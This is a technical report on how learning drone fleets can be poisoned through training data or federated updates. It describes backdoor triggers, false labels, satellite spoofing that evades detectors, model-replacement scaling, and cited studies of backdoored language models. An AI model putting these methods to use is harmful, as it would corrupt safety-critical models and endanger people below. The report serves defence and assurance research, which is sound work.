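# Safety and assurance of autonomous drones that learn from their own sensor data

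## How a drone fleet learns from its own flights

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies without a pilot moving the controls. Companies use them to deliver meals, parcels and blood, to inspect power lines, and to give police or firefighters a view of an emergency before anyone arrives. One person on the ground may supervise several drones at once, often from too far away to see any of them. Regulators call this beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight. A drone flying this way must use its own instruments to determine where it is, what is around it and whether the ground below is clear.

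Machine-learned models now do much of that work. Engineers give a program many labelled pictures instead of writing rules for telling a lawn from a swimming pool. A training procedure then adjusts the program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. An operator can collect new pictures every day it flies, train the next model on them and send that model to every aircraft it owns. The whole fleet can then learn to recognise a clothesline that one drone almost hit. This cycle of recording flights, selecting and labelling data, training, testing, releasing a model and flying it is the fleet learning loop.

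Mistakes spread through the loop as easily as improvements do. If every aircraft carries the same faulty model, many can fail for the same reason, which is known as a common-cause failure. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) lists shared learning among the open problems of drone computing, because one drone's experience can change how the others behave in ways that are hard to predict or audit. The report came out of a December 2025 workshop where the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, brought together 47 experts to consider non-military drones up to 2035.

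### One flight's data, step by step

Suppose a delivery drone descends over a back garden where the family has put up a trampoline since the last aerial survey. As it descends, it records onboard sensor data, which can include images, lidar ranges (distances measured with laser pulses), sound, position, motion and the state of the aircraft's own systems. Few drones carry every kind of sensor. Martin reported in *Pie From the Sky*, an article for the chip maker NVIDIA, that Zipline, a company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda, equipped its older aircraft with satellite navigation, inertial units that measure acceleration and rotation, and microphones for detecting other aircraft. Zipline's newer delivery system relies heavily on cameras.

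The recording then has to leave the aircraft. *How Data in the Cloud Supports Robots in the Sky*, by Gao, Graebert and Jain, describes how this works at Skydio, which makes drones for inspection and public safety. A typical flight produces gigabytes of telemetry and logs. The drones upload them only after landing, because Skydio keeps the onboard computer and radio link free for command and control during flight, and the upload has to finish before the next launch. Software then checks each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, to confirm that the copy in the cloud matches the file that left the drone. A matching hash does not show that the sensor data was accurate, so this check can miss data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places false or misleading examples in training data.

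Most flights resemble flights the model already handles well, so training on them again adds little. Engineers look for unusual flights, such as those where the model's confidence dropped, two sensors disagreed, or a supervisor stepped in. Zipline's *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE* (2026), a job advertisement for engineers who build the company's onboard models, mentions a "data flywheel" that finds interesting samples among customer deliveries. Zipline also asks senior applicants for experience of hard mining, which means searching for examples that the current model gets wrong. The next model does not learn from samples that nobody selects. Butler and colleagues complain that today's drone datasets come from whatever aircraft and places happened to be available, which leaves gaps that show up only when a drone meets conditions the data doesn't cover.

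Our trampoline now needs a label, which a person can add by drawing its outline on the image. Skydio bought this kind of outlining for its obstacle-avoidance and subject-tracking models, according to *Skydio achieves precise, scalable training data for advanced drone autonomy*, a case study by the labelling company Scale AI about its own customer. A larger model can also do the labelling at far lower cost, but any error it makes consistently will enter thousands of labels at once. Zipline's second job advertisement titled *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE* (2026), for offboard systems, describes large cloud models that support the models on the aircraft. Zipline trains these cloud models on aerial surveys, customer deliveries and synthetic data, but does not say whether they also produce labels.

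Training on the labelled examples produces a model version, which is a fixed set of parameters with an identifier that lets the operator release, withdraw or restore it. Engineers test the version on recordings they kept out of training, then in simulation, on the aircraft's computer on a bench, and in test flights. If it passes, the operator sends it out as an over-the-air update, meaning software or a model version delivered to the aircraft by network. The aircraft then fly over new gardens with it, and the loop starts again. The loop can repeat quickly; Zipline tells job applicants that each of them will ship a new feature, and sometimes a new model, about every six weeks.

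### What the models decide

Retraining changes only the learned parts of a drone's software, so it matters which parts those are.

Obstacle detection is the clearest example. Amazon says that its MK30 delivery drone uses trained algorithms to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and that it can avoid trampolines or clotheslines missing from satellite imagery as it descends. Learned models also help choose the delivery spot. The delivery company Wing explains in *Do delivery drones have cameras?* that light sensors measure the distance to the ground and nearby objects, while learned vision models classify what lies below as roads, trees and so on. If a car is in the way, the drone moves over slightly. Zipline's cloud team also models customers' preferences and whether an address is suitable for delivery.

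Drones estimate their position by combining satellite navigation with inertial measurements and, on some aircraft, camera images. Statistical filters have done this for decades. A learned model can do part of it, for instance by matching the camera's view to a stored map, but the operators' public accounts do not make clear how much their aircraft rely on learning for this task. Route planning also mixes methods. Amazon builds a detailed model of the operating area before a flight and computes paths that avoid known buildings, bridges and power lines. Zipline uses learned perception to identify the shape and type of the surroundings, and a separate planner uses this information to decide how the aircraft moves.

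Conventional flight control software runs beneath all of these. It keeps the aircraft stable and turns a chosen path into commands for motors and control surfaces. On Zipline's aircraft, it makes small corrections roughly every 20 milliseconds. Engineers derive such code from the physics of flight and can read it line by line. Retraining a perception model doesn't change this code, but that offers limited protection, because a controller that works correctly will still fly the aircraft accurately to a spot the model has wrongly labelled as lawn.

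### Where the learning happens

An operator can train centrally for the whole fleet, have each aircraft do some of the training, or let each aircraft keep learning on its own. The choice affects privacy and speed, but the most important factor for safety is whether anyone can examine a change before an aircraft flies with it.

In central training with frozen models, the aircraft collect data, the operator trains the model in a data centre, and the parameters stay fixed in flight. The operator can train on data from the whole fleet, with far more computing power than a drone can carry. The model is a single file, so the operator can test the exact parameters that will fly before releasing them, as could a regulator or outside assessor with access to the file. They have to run the model on many cases, because nobody can tell from the parameters how it will behave. Butler and colleagues call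 for methods of proving properties of networks with several million parameters, and expect that work to take five to eight years. However, recordings of people's gardens leave the aircraft, and a drone that meets something new cannot learn from it until the next release.

In **federated learning**, each drone trains on its own recordings and shares changes to the model instead of the raw data. A server combines the changes, typically by averaging them, and sends the result back. This may reduce the amount of data transmitted, depending on how large the changes are. The operator can still test the combined model before release, provided the drones do not fly on their local changes in the meantime. But because the images stay on the aircraft, the operator cannot inspect them centrally if, for example, the new model starts treating wet roads as safe landing ground. Butler and colleagues list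 federated learning among the approaches that could yield auditable training data from working drones, with a horizon of four to six years. Zipline and Skydio, the operators that give the most detail about their data systems, describe uploads to the cloud.

**Adaptation on the aircraft after deployment.** The model changes during its working life without going back to a data centre. This makes adaptation faster and removes the need for a network, which may be unavailable over a disaster site. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design. The main networks stay frozen after they leave the laboratory, and a separate memory holds "competence capsules", each of which stores one skill and the situation that calls for it. When the machine meets a case slightly outside its experience, it adapts the nearest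 stored skill to the new geometry and acts. If the system judges that the action succeeded, it writes a new capsule in a single step, without retraining the frozen networks or needing a label from an operator. The memory has a fixed size, and new capsules can only extend families of skills that the machine already has.

In the tests by Singh and colleagues, this raised the rate of successful actions on a stream of varied cases from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. A separate simulation measured forgetting. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.5 percentage points after later ones, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method of retraining a model through small add-on sets of parameters. These are good results for a hard problem, but they don't show how well the design would work on drones carrying parcels over a city. Only one of the five machines in the study was a drone, a quadrotor; the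 others were a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an off-road vehicle. Most of the team works for Skylark Labs, the company behind the design, and the training data for the physical machines is the company's own. Success at a task is also not a measure of safety in flight. The design learns from successes, and the paper doesn't cover how it might correct itself after failures in the field, so an aircraft would learn nothing from a near miss this way.

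Inspection is the harder problem for an aviation authority, because the system itself decides that an action went well and makes the new capsule available before any person has seen it. After a week, 1,000 drones that left the factory with the same model version could hold 1,000 different memories, and the authority could learn little about one by testing another. Singh and colleagues claim formal limits on how far a capsule can influence behaviour, proved under stated assumptions. An operator could in principle require a review of each capsule before use, but the fleet would then learn much more slowly.

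Butler and colleagues estimate that fleet learning that preserves both safety and auditability will take five to seven years. Their modest target for 2028 is shared learning across five to ten different drone types, without new learning erasing what the drones already know. They also note that under current frameworks every model update in theory requires fresh certification, which a fleet that updates every six weeks could hardly sustain. Of the three arrangements, central training with frozen models fits most easily with approving a fixed product.

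### What operators have published

Zipline comes closest to describing the whole loop in public. Its July 2026 job advertisements cover selecting samples from deliveries, annotation, training, evaluation and release to the aircraft. They describe the work Zipline wants its engineers to do, but they don't record which model flew when. According to its privacy page, Zipline stores flight data on cloud servers, blurs people in the delivery area and uses data to improve operations. Zipline does not say whether it blurs people before using the data for training, which would matter for a model that has to notice a child on a lawn.

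According to its statement of principles, Skydio uses customers' recordings to improve flight functions such as obstacle avoidance, where customers' terms allow it. Its contract separates the use of customer media for support, safety improvements and root-cause analysis from its use for general product development. Customers can refuse the product-development use at any time, but the refusal does not apply to material Skydio already holds. Skydio removes identifying details from the material it keeps for development and aggregates it. This is good for privacy, but it may also make it harder to find every recording from one suspect aircraft.

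The privacy policy in Wing's *Service Terms & Conditions* says that navigation cameras capture low-resolution overhead images during deliveries, and that the company uses the data it collects to improve its services. That wording would permit Wing to train models on this data, but it doesn't show that Wing does so. Amazon confirms that its models are trained, but does not say in its accounts of the MK30 whether the training examples come from customer flights.

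A delivery fleet can also operate without keeping images from its flights. Manna says in *What Do Our Drones See When They Fly?* that its drones take a single low-resolution picture before each delivery to check that the spot is clear, then delete it, with no exception for "service improvement". The company collects flight data, details of delivery spots and weather data, according to *We just deliver*. It could therefore learn from wind or battery behaviour, but by its own account it keeps no pictures to train a better obstacle detector on.

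Companies publish far more about ordinary fault analysis than about machine learning, and readers can easily confuse the two because both start from the same recordings. Gao and colleagues describe how Skydio used flight telemetry to trace complaints about wrong battery readings to a supplier's chip, then found every affected customer and sent out a software fix. Amazon noticed in its flight data that dust could disturb an altitude sensor, and paused the fleet while it made changes. Zipline gives the most detailed example. In March 2025 its testers cut power to one motor of an aircraft that was running new control software. The aircraft began to oscillate, could not dock, and came down by parachute onto a safety barrier. Engineers found that the software's corrections were adding to the oscillation, so they slowed some of them to one every 200 milliseconds. They then repeated the case in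 simulation and on a bench, and flew more than 1,000 test flights within three days.

In all three cases people identified a cause and made a specific change. Retraining a model doesn't produce a list of specific changes like these. Training on new examples of trampolines shifts parameters that also affect how the model treats ponds and parked cars, and only testing will reveal those effects. Even software that engineers can read may behave in ways they didn't expect. Zipline's faulty version had already passed tens of thousands of simulated flights and hundreds of real ones.

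In these documents, none of the five companies gives the share of flights used for training, the error rate of its labels, the test results of a model version, or a case in which it withdrew a version. In slides hosted by the International Civil Aviation Organization, Zipline (2026) asks regulators for rules that "enable learning loops" and do not keep resetting approvals. "Learning loops" may well refer to lessons from operations in general, whether or not that includes retrained models.

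### An invented fleet for the arithmetic

No operator publishes enough data to calculate with, so this section uses an invented fleet of 1,000 drones. Each drone makes six 20-minute flights in a 12-hour day, so the fleet makes 6,000 flights and logs 2,000 flight hours a day. Since each drone flies for two of the 12 hours, an average of one sixth of the fleet, or about 167 drones, is in the air at any moment. The number would be higher at mealtimes.

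The fleet is large but realistic. Zipline reports a delivery every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day worldwide, and Wing claims thousands a day. Skydio's customers make 60,000 to 70,000 flights a month, a little over 2,000 a day, using many more aircraft, each flying far less often.

Butler and colleagues point out that an error rate of 0.1 per cent, harmless in a system that recommends films, can be catastrophic in flight control. If each flight in the invented fleet required one judgement about the ground below, the fleet would make six wrong judgements a day at that rate, though most might do no damage.

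The same figures show why the selection of recordings matters so much. Watching 2,000 hours of recordings a day at normal speed would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts. A new model version is released every six weeks, and the fleet makes 252,000 flights in that time. If the selection software kept one flight in a thousand, all the new material for the model used by 1,000 aircraft would come from 252 recordings.

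## Poisoned data collected in flight

Those 252 recordings would come from gardens, roofs and streets that the operator does not control. Anyone who can put an object on a lawn can change what a delivery drone films there. If the recording is selected for training, it arrives with a valid hash and a genuine flight log, so an attacker does not need to break into an aircraft or a data centre. Most people who rearrange a garden mean no harm, and the fleet should learn from changes such as a new trampoline. A strange scene becomes a problem when the model learns something false from it, which usually requires a wrong label as well.

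### A formal definition

Let D be the set of honest training examples, each a pair (x, y) made up of a recording x and its label y. An attacker contributes a set Δ of false or misleading pairs, so the operator trains on

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ m.

Here |Δ| is the number of examples in Δ, and m is the largest number the attacker can get into the data. Without this limit, the attacker could teach the model anything. m is small for someone placing objects on the ground, but may be large for a dishonest worker at a labelling company.

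Researchers often state the limit as a share, |Δ| / |D′|. *LaserGuider* (2024), which describes a backdoor triggered by laser light, forms its poisoned training set by the same kind of union but divides by the size of the original set. The two shares are nearly equal when Δ is small. An attacker who changes existing labels replaces examples instead of adding them, so D also loses the originals.

Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average error over D′. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a pair in Δ from a pair in D, and every pair has equal weight unless the operator samples some more often than others.

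The contents of Δ depend on the attacker's aim. Wrong labels scattered at random make the model less accurate in general. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for one chosen thing, such as the roof of a particular building, and leaves its other answers alone. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer only when a trigger is present, and this can happen wherever someone puts the trigger. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and by the model's accuracy on clean inputs, both of which are high for a dangerous backdoor.

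### How false examples get in

Many kinds of altered scene can fool a model that has finished training. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of vision systems for cars, describes road posters that make detectors report objects that do not exist, electronic displays that show fake pedestrians, and 3D-printed shapes that lidar models mistake for vehicles. Drones have similar weaknesses. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a simulated emergency landing in which a sign on a crowded roof led a drone to choose that roof over an empty one in 68.1 per cent of trials. Centrum.cz's *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník* reports tests with real aircraft in which a patterned umbrella drew camera-guided drones towards the person holding it. Two of the three drone models crashed in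 most flights.

These attacks deceive the model in flight, but they poison its training data only if the recording goes back into training with the model's mistaken answer as its label. If a human annotator correctly labels the poster as a poster, the recording becomes a useful training example.

An altered scene can also mislead the model when every label is correct. If an unusual object appears beside good landing spots in many recordings, the model may learn to treat the object as a sign of safe ground. A trigger can also look ordinary. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for a backdoor in an object detector, and such a person would attract little attention in a street.

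Sometimes a sensor gives a false reading of a genuine scene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes light patterns that made stereo cameras on drones measure obstacles where there were none. If the operator keeps the recording of such a flight, the false obstacle stays in the data. A wrong position can do similar damage, because software that takes its labels from a map would give a pond the label of the lawn next door. In one experiment cited in the survey, delaying lidar by a single frame reduced a 3D detector's average precision by 88.5 per cent. A faulty clock could cause the same mismatch between camera and lidar in stored recordings, and labels drawn on the camera image would then miss the lidar points they belong to.

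People who assign labels have more direct power over the model than people in gardens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of language models often get training data from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, though researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have for planting text on the web. Drone operators buy labelling too. Labellers can also do damage by accident. If their guide doesn't mention artificial grass, they can give it the same wrong label thousands of times.

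### When a model labels its own data

A fleet can also corrupt its own training data if one model's outputs become the labels that train the next version. Random errors do limited harm because correct labels on similar images outweigh them, but the next version can learn a false pattern from consistent errors.

Suppose the labelling model tends to mistake ponds covered in duckweed for lawn, and a six-week batch of data contains 40 such ponds. The model labels 30 of them lawn with high confidence. It is unsure about the other ten, so they go to a human reviewer, who corrects them. The next version trains on 30 wrong labels and ten right ones, and may well learn that duckweed is lawn. If the operator then uses that version for labelling, it will probably be more confident about duckweed, and fewer ponds will reach the reviewer in the next batch. Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers makes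 good use of their time, but it cannot correct the model's confident mistakes. To find those, the operator would also have to review a random sample of the confident labels.

Flight outcomes reveal only some labelling errors. If a drone lands on a pond that the model labelled safe, the operator knows the label was wrong. If the model wrongly rejects a safe lawn, the drone moves to another spot or flies home, so no landing shows that the lawn was safe. The fleet could reject more and more of these safe places without any incident revealing the error.

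This is unintentional, so it is not data poisoning, but it makes poisoning easier. A poster that fools the labelling model causes it to assign the wrong label, so an attacker with access only to the garden no longer needs help from anyone inside the labelling company.

### Backdoors in landing and route planning

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested a backdoor on a task that delivery drones perform. They filmed landing pads from their own aircraft, extracted more than 5,000 images and used 60 per cent of them for training. They then added a small chessboard pattern to 30 per cent of the training images (about 900) and gave those images wrong labels. The trained network was right on 96.4 per cent of clean test images and 73.3 per cent of images with the pattern.

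This attack is weaker than it sounds. Even if every error on the patterned images was the one the attacker wanted, the success rate would be below 27 per cent. The attack also required poisoning almost a third of the training data, far more than someone with access to a few gardens could supply. The researchers added the pattern to stored images and tested the model on stored images, without flying it. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, notes that backdoors made this way are hard to transfer to the physical world because environmental conditions interfere with them. The experiment shows that a landing model can acquire a backdoor from false examples, but not that an outsider could plant one by altering what drones film.

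*SSD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a "backdoor" attack on route planning. The attacker feeds false satellite positions and velocities to the statistical filter that combines them with inertial measurements, and the drone's own movement acts as the trigger. The name "backdoor" is an analogy, because the attack doesn't poison training data or plant anything in a learned model. During steady straight flight the attack shifts the reported position, and when the drone accelerates it distorts the reported velocity. The filter uses fixed settings for how reliable each source is. Manoeuvres make its predictions less accurate, so it relies more on the false satellite data.

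Wang and colleagues tried this on the navigation filter of PX4, an open-source autopilot, and on a variant of it. They supplied inertial data 160 times a second and satellite data once a second along three short paths. They name no flight simulator and describe no test with a real aircraft. For the standard PX4 filter, the position errors were:

| Path | Duration | Average error, normal → attacked | Error at the end, normal → attacked |
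|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 s | 0.95 m → 5.68 m | 1.80 m → 5.89 m |
| Spiral | 48 s | 1.31 m → 4.09 m | 1.78 m → 6.15 m |
| U-shape | 71 s | 1.46 m → 5.38 m | 0.95 m → 10.47 m |

Across the three paths, the average error under attack was about 4.3 times its normal value, and the final error was 5.9 times. Wang and colleagues report increases of 425 and 591 per cent, but by their own figures the errors rose to those percentages of normal, so the increases were 325 and 491 per cent.

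The attack also went undetected most of the time. The result of a standard statistical check, which compares each satellite reading with the filter's prediction, stayed within the accepted range. Of two detectors designed for drones, one never raised an alarm. The other raised one only on the spiral path, after 31 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds in earlier work on cruder attacks. However, the attacker must know the filter's settings and follow the drone's motion as it flies. Wang and colleagues put the chance that a camera loses track of a drone at more than 73 per cent after 60 seconds, and the U-shaped flight lasted longer than that.

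The effects could outlast the attack in a fleet that learns from its flights. If the operator kept the U-shaped flight as training data, the last images from that flight would be recorded with positions about ten metres off. Screening the logs with the same statistical check would not remove those images.

Researchers have built true backdoors for 3D perception as well. Li and colleagues list two attacks on 3D object detectors and one on models that classify lidar points, all of which work through poisoned training data. They report that, as of their survey, nobody had proposed a dedicated defence against these attacks, so there were no test results for one. The four backdoor defences they summarise protect general-purpose image encoders, and they describe defence research for task-specific camera models as limited. An operator that relies on lidar can still filter its data and compare sensors,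 but neither method was designed for this threat.

### Twelve flights past an altered site

Suppose that 12 of the invented fleet's 6,000 flights in a day pass one altered site and that all 12 recordings would get a false label. They make up 0.2 per cent of the data. But the pipeline looks for unusual flights, and an odd object on the ground makes a flight unusual. If the pipeline samples such flights 20 times as often as others, the 12 flights count as 240 against 5,988 ordinary ones, and their share rises to 240 / 6,228, or nearly 4 per cent. For an original share p and a sampling factor k, the new share is kp / (1 − p + kp).

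If another 300 flights a day also counted as unusual, they would dilute the effect, but the altered site's share would still be 2 per cent, ten times its starting share. Over a six-week cycle in which the operator keeps 252 recordings, a share of nearly 4 per cent means about ten recordings of the altered site, compared with an average of at most one without the extra sampling.

Whether ten recordings could do harm depends partly on whether a model responds to the number of poisoned examples or to their share of the training data. The best-known evidence comes from language models. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked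 at every size, even though the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and only 0.00016 per cent of its training text was poisoned. With 100 documents it did not work. In a later stage of training, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

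*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but its threshold was higher, so 250 is not a universal threshold. In 161 training runs on a language model that operates software tools, no attempt to plant a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Most attempts began to succeed at about 1,000.

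Neither result concerns drones. The figure of 250 documents can't be read as 250 flights, because a model that classifies ground from images differs from a language model in its size, its data and what it has to learn. *CIS-BA* is closer to the problem, since it attacked a camera-based object detector. Its attack success rate levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9 per cent of the training data. But the experiment raised that share by adding more images with the trigger, which also raised their number, so it doesn't show which of the two determined the success rate.

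An operator therefore has to plan for both possibilities. If the share of poisoned images matters, frequent sampling has raised the altered site's share from well below the 0.9 per cent in *CIS-BA* to about four times that figure. If the number matters, collecting more clean flights elsewhere gives no protection, and every further pass over the site adds more poisoned images. Counting recordings can understate that number, because a drone that films the site for ten seconds and stores one image a second produces ten training images per flight. Ten recordings could therefore supply 100.

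### Filtering the data

Filtering removes suspect examples before training. Software can compare the labels of similar pictures, search for repeated patterns, or set aside examples the current model handles poorly. The last method conflicts with the purpose of the loop, which is to collect such examples. A filter strict enough to remove every unusual picture of a lawn would also remove useful ones, such as a picture of a lawn with a trampoline.

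*RPP* (2026) offers a filter with a mathematical guarantee for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, as hazards are likely to be in flight recordings. Poisoning just 0.3 per cent of an extremely unbalanced dataset could produce an attack success rate above 95 per cent. The filter is guaranteed to detect a poisoned example if the trigger changes it by more than a calculated amount. The guarantee does not cover smaller triggers, but in the tests these did not readily create a reliable backdoor. These results are encouraging for protecting stored images against tampering, but the guarantee treats a trigger as a change to an existing example. If the trigger was a real object in the garden when the drone flew over, the recording has no unaltered original.

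Checking labels can also miss poisoned images. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) describes how to plant a backdoor with correctly labelled images that do not contain the trigger, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them. The method requires invisible changes to the image files, which someone in a garden cannot make. An operator who rechecks each file's hash just before training will detect any change made after the drone computed the hash.

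Capping how many recordings each site contributes is a cruder measure, but it works well against poison from a single place. With a cap of one per release, the altered site would supply one recording instead of ten, which reduces both the number of poisoned recordings and their share of the data. The operator needs data lineage to enforce the cap, because it has to know where each example came from. An attacker could respond by altering more sites, but that would take more effort and increase the risk of discovery. The cap does little against the duckweed error, because the labelling model makes it all over the city.

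### Comparing sensors and keeping a trusted test set

Extra sensors help most against false readings, especially if they work differently from the originals. If a picture of a hole is printed on flat ground, lidar will measure a flat surface where the camera sees a hole. Matching camera images to a stored map may reveal a false satellite position. A second identical camera adds much less, because the same picture would fool both.

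Different types of sensors can give readings that are consistent but false. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image, which researchers evaluated on five models that combine the two sensors. They also describe a patch that hides pedestrians from ordinary and infrared cameras at once. These experiments concerned cars, but drones that combine the same sensors may have similar weaknesses. In other cases, all the sensor readings are correct but the label is wrong. For example, a camera and lidar will correctly record a pond covered in duckweed as green and flat, but neither reading shows that the label "lawn" is wrong.

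A trusted test set is a collection of recordings that the operator gathers and labels separately from the training data, under tighter control. If poison has made the model worse in general, its score on this set should fall. Backdoors are much harder to find this way, because the operator does not know the trigger and so has not included it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on two standard collections of small images, and they succeeded on 96.7 to 100 per cent of triggered images. Accuracy on clean pictures of handwritten digits changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and the worst loss on pictures of clothing was 3.3 points. An operator could mistake a drop that small for the normal variation between two model versions.

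Newer and larger models show the same behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned language models were as capable as clean ones. After further training on other tasks, they never produced the attacker's output in response to ordinary prompts in the main test.

Engineers often set aside a random part of their data for testing, which can hide poisoning. If the data include an altered site, it can appear in both the training and test sets, and the model then scores higher for repeating the false label. Self-labelling causes the same problem when one model labels both sets, because a new version scores higher by copying the old one's mistakes. Only separate recordings with independently checked labels would reveal either fault.

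Later rounds of clean data may weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned language model on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly fell, but how far and how fast varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text. A drone operator could not rely on this, particularly while the fleet keeps filming the altered site.

### The search for real cases

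A non-exhaustive news search in October 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning an operating drone fleet's training data. It mostly returned warnings, such as ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, which relies largely on laboratory studies of language models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that armed forces will try to corrupt the data behind one another's decision-support systems, but reports no attack on a drone fleet's training data. Research on drone security has concentrated on other routes of attack. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) groups the known threats to off-the-shelf drones under hardware, software, communications and sensors.

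The closest real event in these accounts involves text. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Later research found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. The network published material where AI companies' systems would find it, so it did not have to break into any of the companies. Someone might similarly alter a place that drones film. The citations don't prove that the material changed any model during training, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just looked up.

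No drone cases have been confirmed, perhaps because attackers have easier methods, because few fleets yet learn from their own flights in a way worth attacking, or because attacks have gone unnoticed. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and an accident caused by a poisoned label would at first look like an ordinary perception error. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the training recordings, the history of their labels and the exact model version on the aircraft.

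## Poisoned updates when drones train together

An investigator would have even less evidence after federated learning, because the recordings stay on the aircraft. A drone that has filmed an altered site may send the server a harmful change to the model even though nobody has touched its software. An attacker who controls a drone, or has stolen its credentials, can skip training and send any numbers they choose, which the server will mix into the model that the whole fleet uses. Researchers call this model poisoning.

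### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for phones, whose data is often too private or too large to upload. Their method is now the standard one. At the start of a round, the server sends the current model, w, to a group of participants. Participant k trains it on its own n_k examples, which produces a local model w_k, and returns the result. The server then computes

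w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k,

where n is the total number of examples held by the group. A participant with more examples therefore has more weight.

The server does this separately for every parameter. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, and three drones with 300, 100 and 100 images return values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50. The new value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.54. The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

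The weights add up to 1, so the rule can also be written in terms of each drone's update, Δ_k = w_k − w:

w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k.

This rule does not check that a drone trained as instructed or has as many examples as it reports. If 99 drones each report 1,000 images and a compromised one reports 100,000, the compromised drone gets just over half the total weight. The server can prevent this by capping n_k or by weighting all drones equally. Some proposals for drone fleets create a similar weakness by giving more weight to drones that report higher accuracy. The server cannot check the reported accuracy because it has no access to the drones' private data.

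### How one drone can dominate the average

Suppose 100 drones take part with equal weight. A compromised drone has a backdoored model, X. If it sends the honest difference, X − w, the average reduces that difference to a hundredth, and the backdoor will probably have little effect. If it sends 100 × (X − w), the enlargement cancels the weight of 1/100:

w_new = X + (1/100) × (sum of the 99 honest updates).

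Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new model is close to X. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) called this attack "model replacement" and found that it could plant a backdoor in a single round. The attack still worked well when the attacker enlarged the update by less than the full factor.

Later work is less alarming. In *Curse or Redemption* (2021), enlarging malicious models 5 and 10 times raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy, which made the attack easier to notice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds as the model forgets it. Unprotected averaging is still vulnerable, because the arithmetic holds for any model.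 But an update 100 times the usual size is easy to spot, so the attack works best against a server that does not check the updates it receives.

### Limiting the size of an update

The server can measure the length of each update, written ‖Δ‖, and shrink any update longer than a limit C:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / C).

Updates shorter than C pass unchanged. With 100 equally weighted participants, one attacker can move the model by at most C/100 in a round, however large an update it sends.

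However, the limit applies to each round separately. An attacker who pushes in the same direction for 50 rounds can contribute up to 50 × C/100 = C/2. Honest updates may counteract this, so C/2 is a maximum, but unlike the attacker's, they do not all point the same way.

A single attacker also has to take part in every round to reach C/2. If the example fleet's server picks 100 of the 1,000 drones at random each round, one compromised drone will take part in about five of 50 rounds and contribute at most about C/20. Ten compromised drones would average one attacker per round, which brings the total back to about C/2.

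C/2 measures how far the parameters have moved, which is a poor indicator of danger. A small movement might make the model accept one particular roof as a landing site, while a much larger one might make no practical difference. Lowering C also slows learning from uncompromised drones, because a drone that encounters snow for the first time may legitimately need to send a large update.

### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

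Replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean gives more protection. Suppose five drones propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 to one parameter, and the last comes from an attacker. The average is 20.84, but the median, or middle value, is 1.1. A trimmed mean discards the f lowest and f highest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it is also 1.1. The server applies the chosen rule to each parameter separately.

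Distance-based rules compare whole updates. Krum selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Similarity-based rules compare the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Enlarging an update does not change its direction, so a server that relies on similarity must also limit the size of updates.

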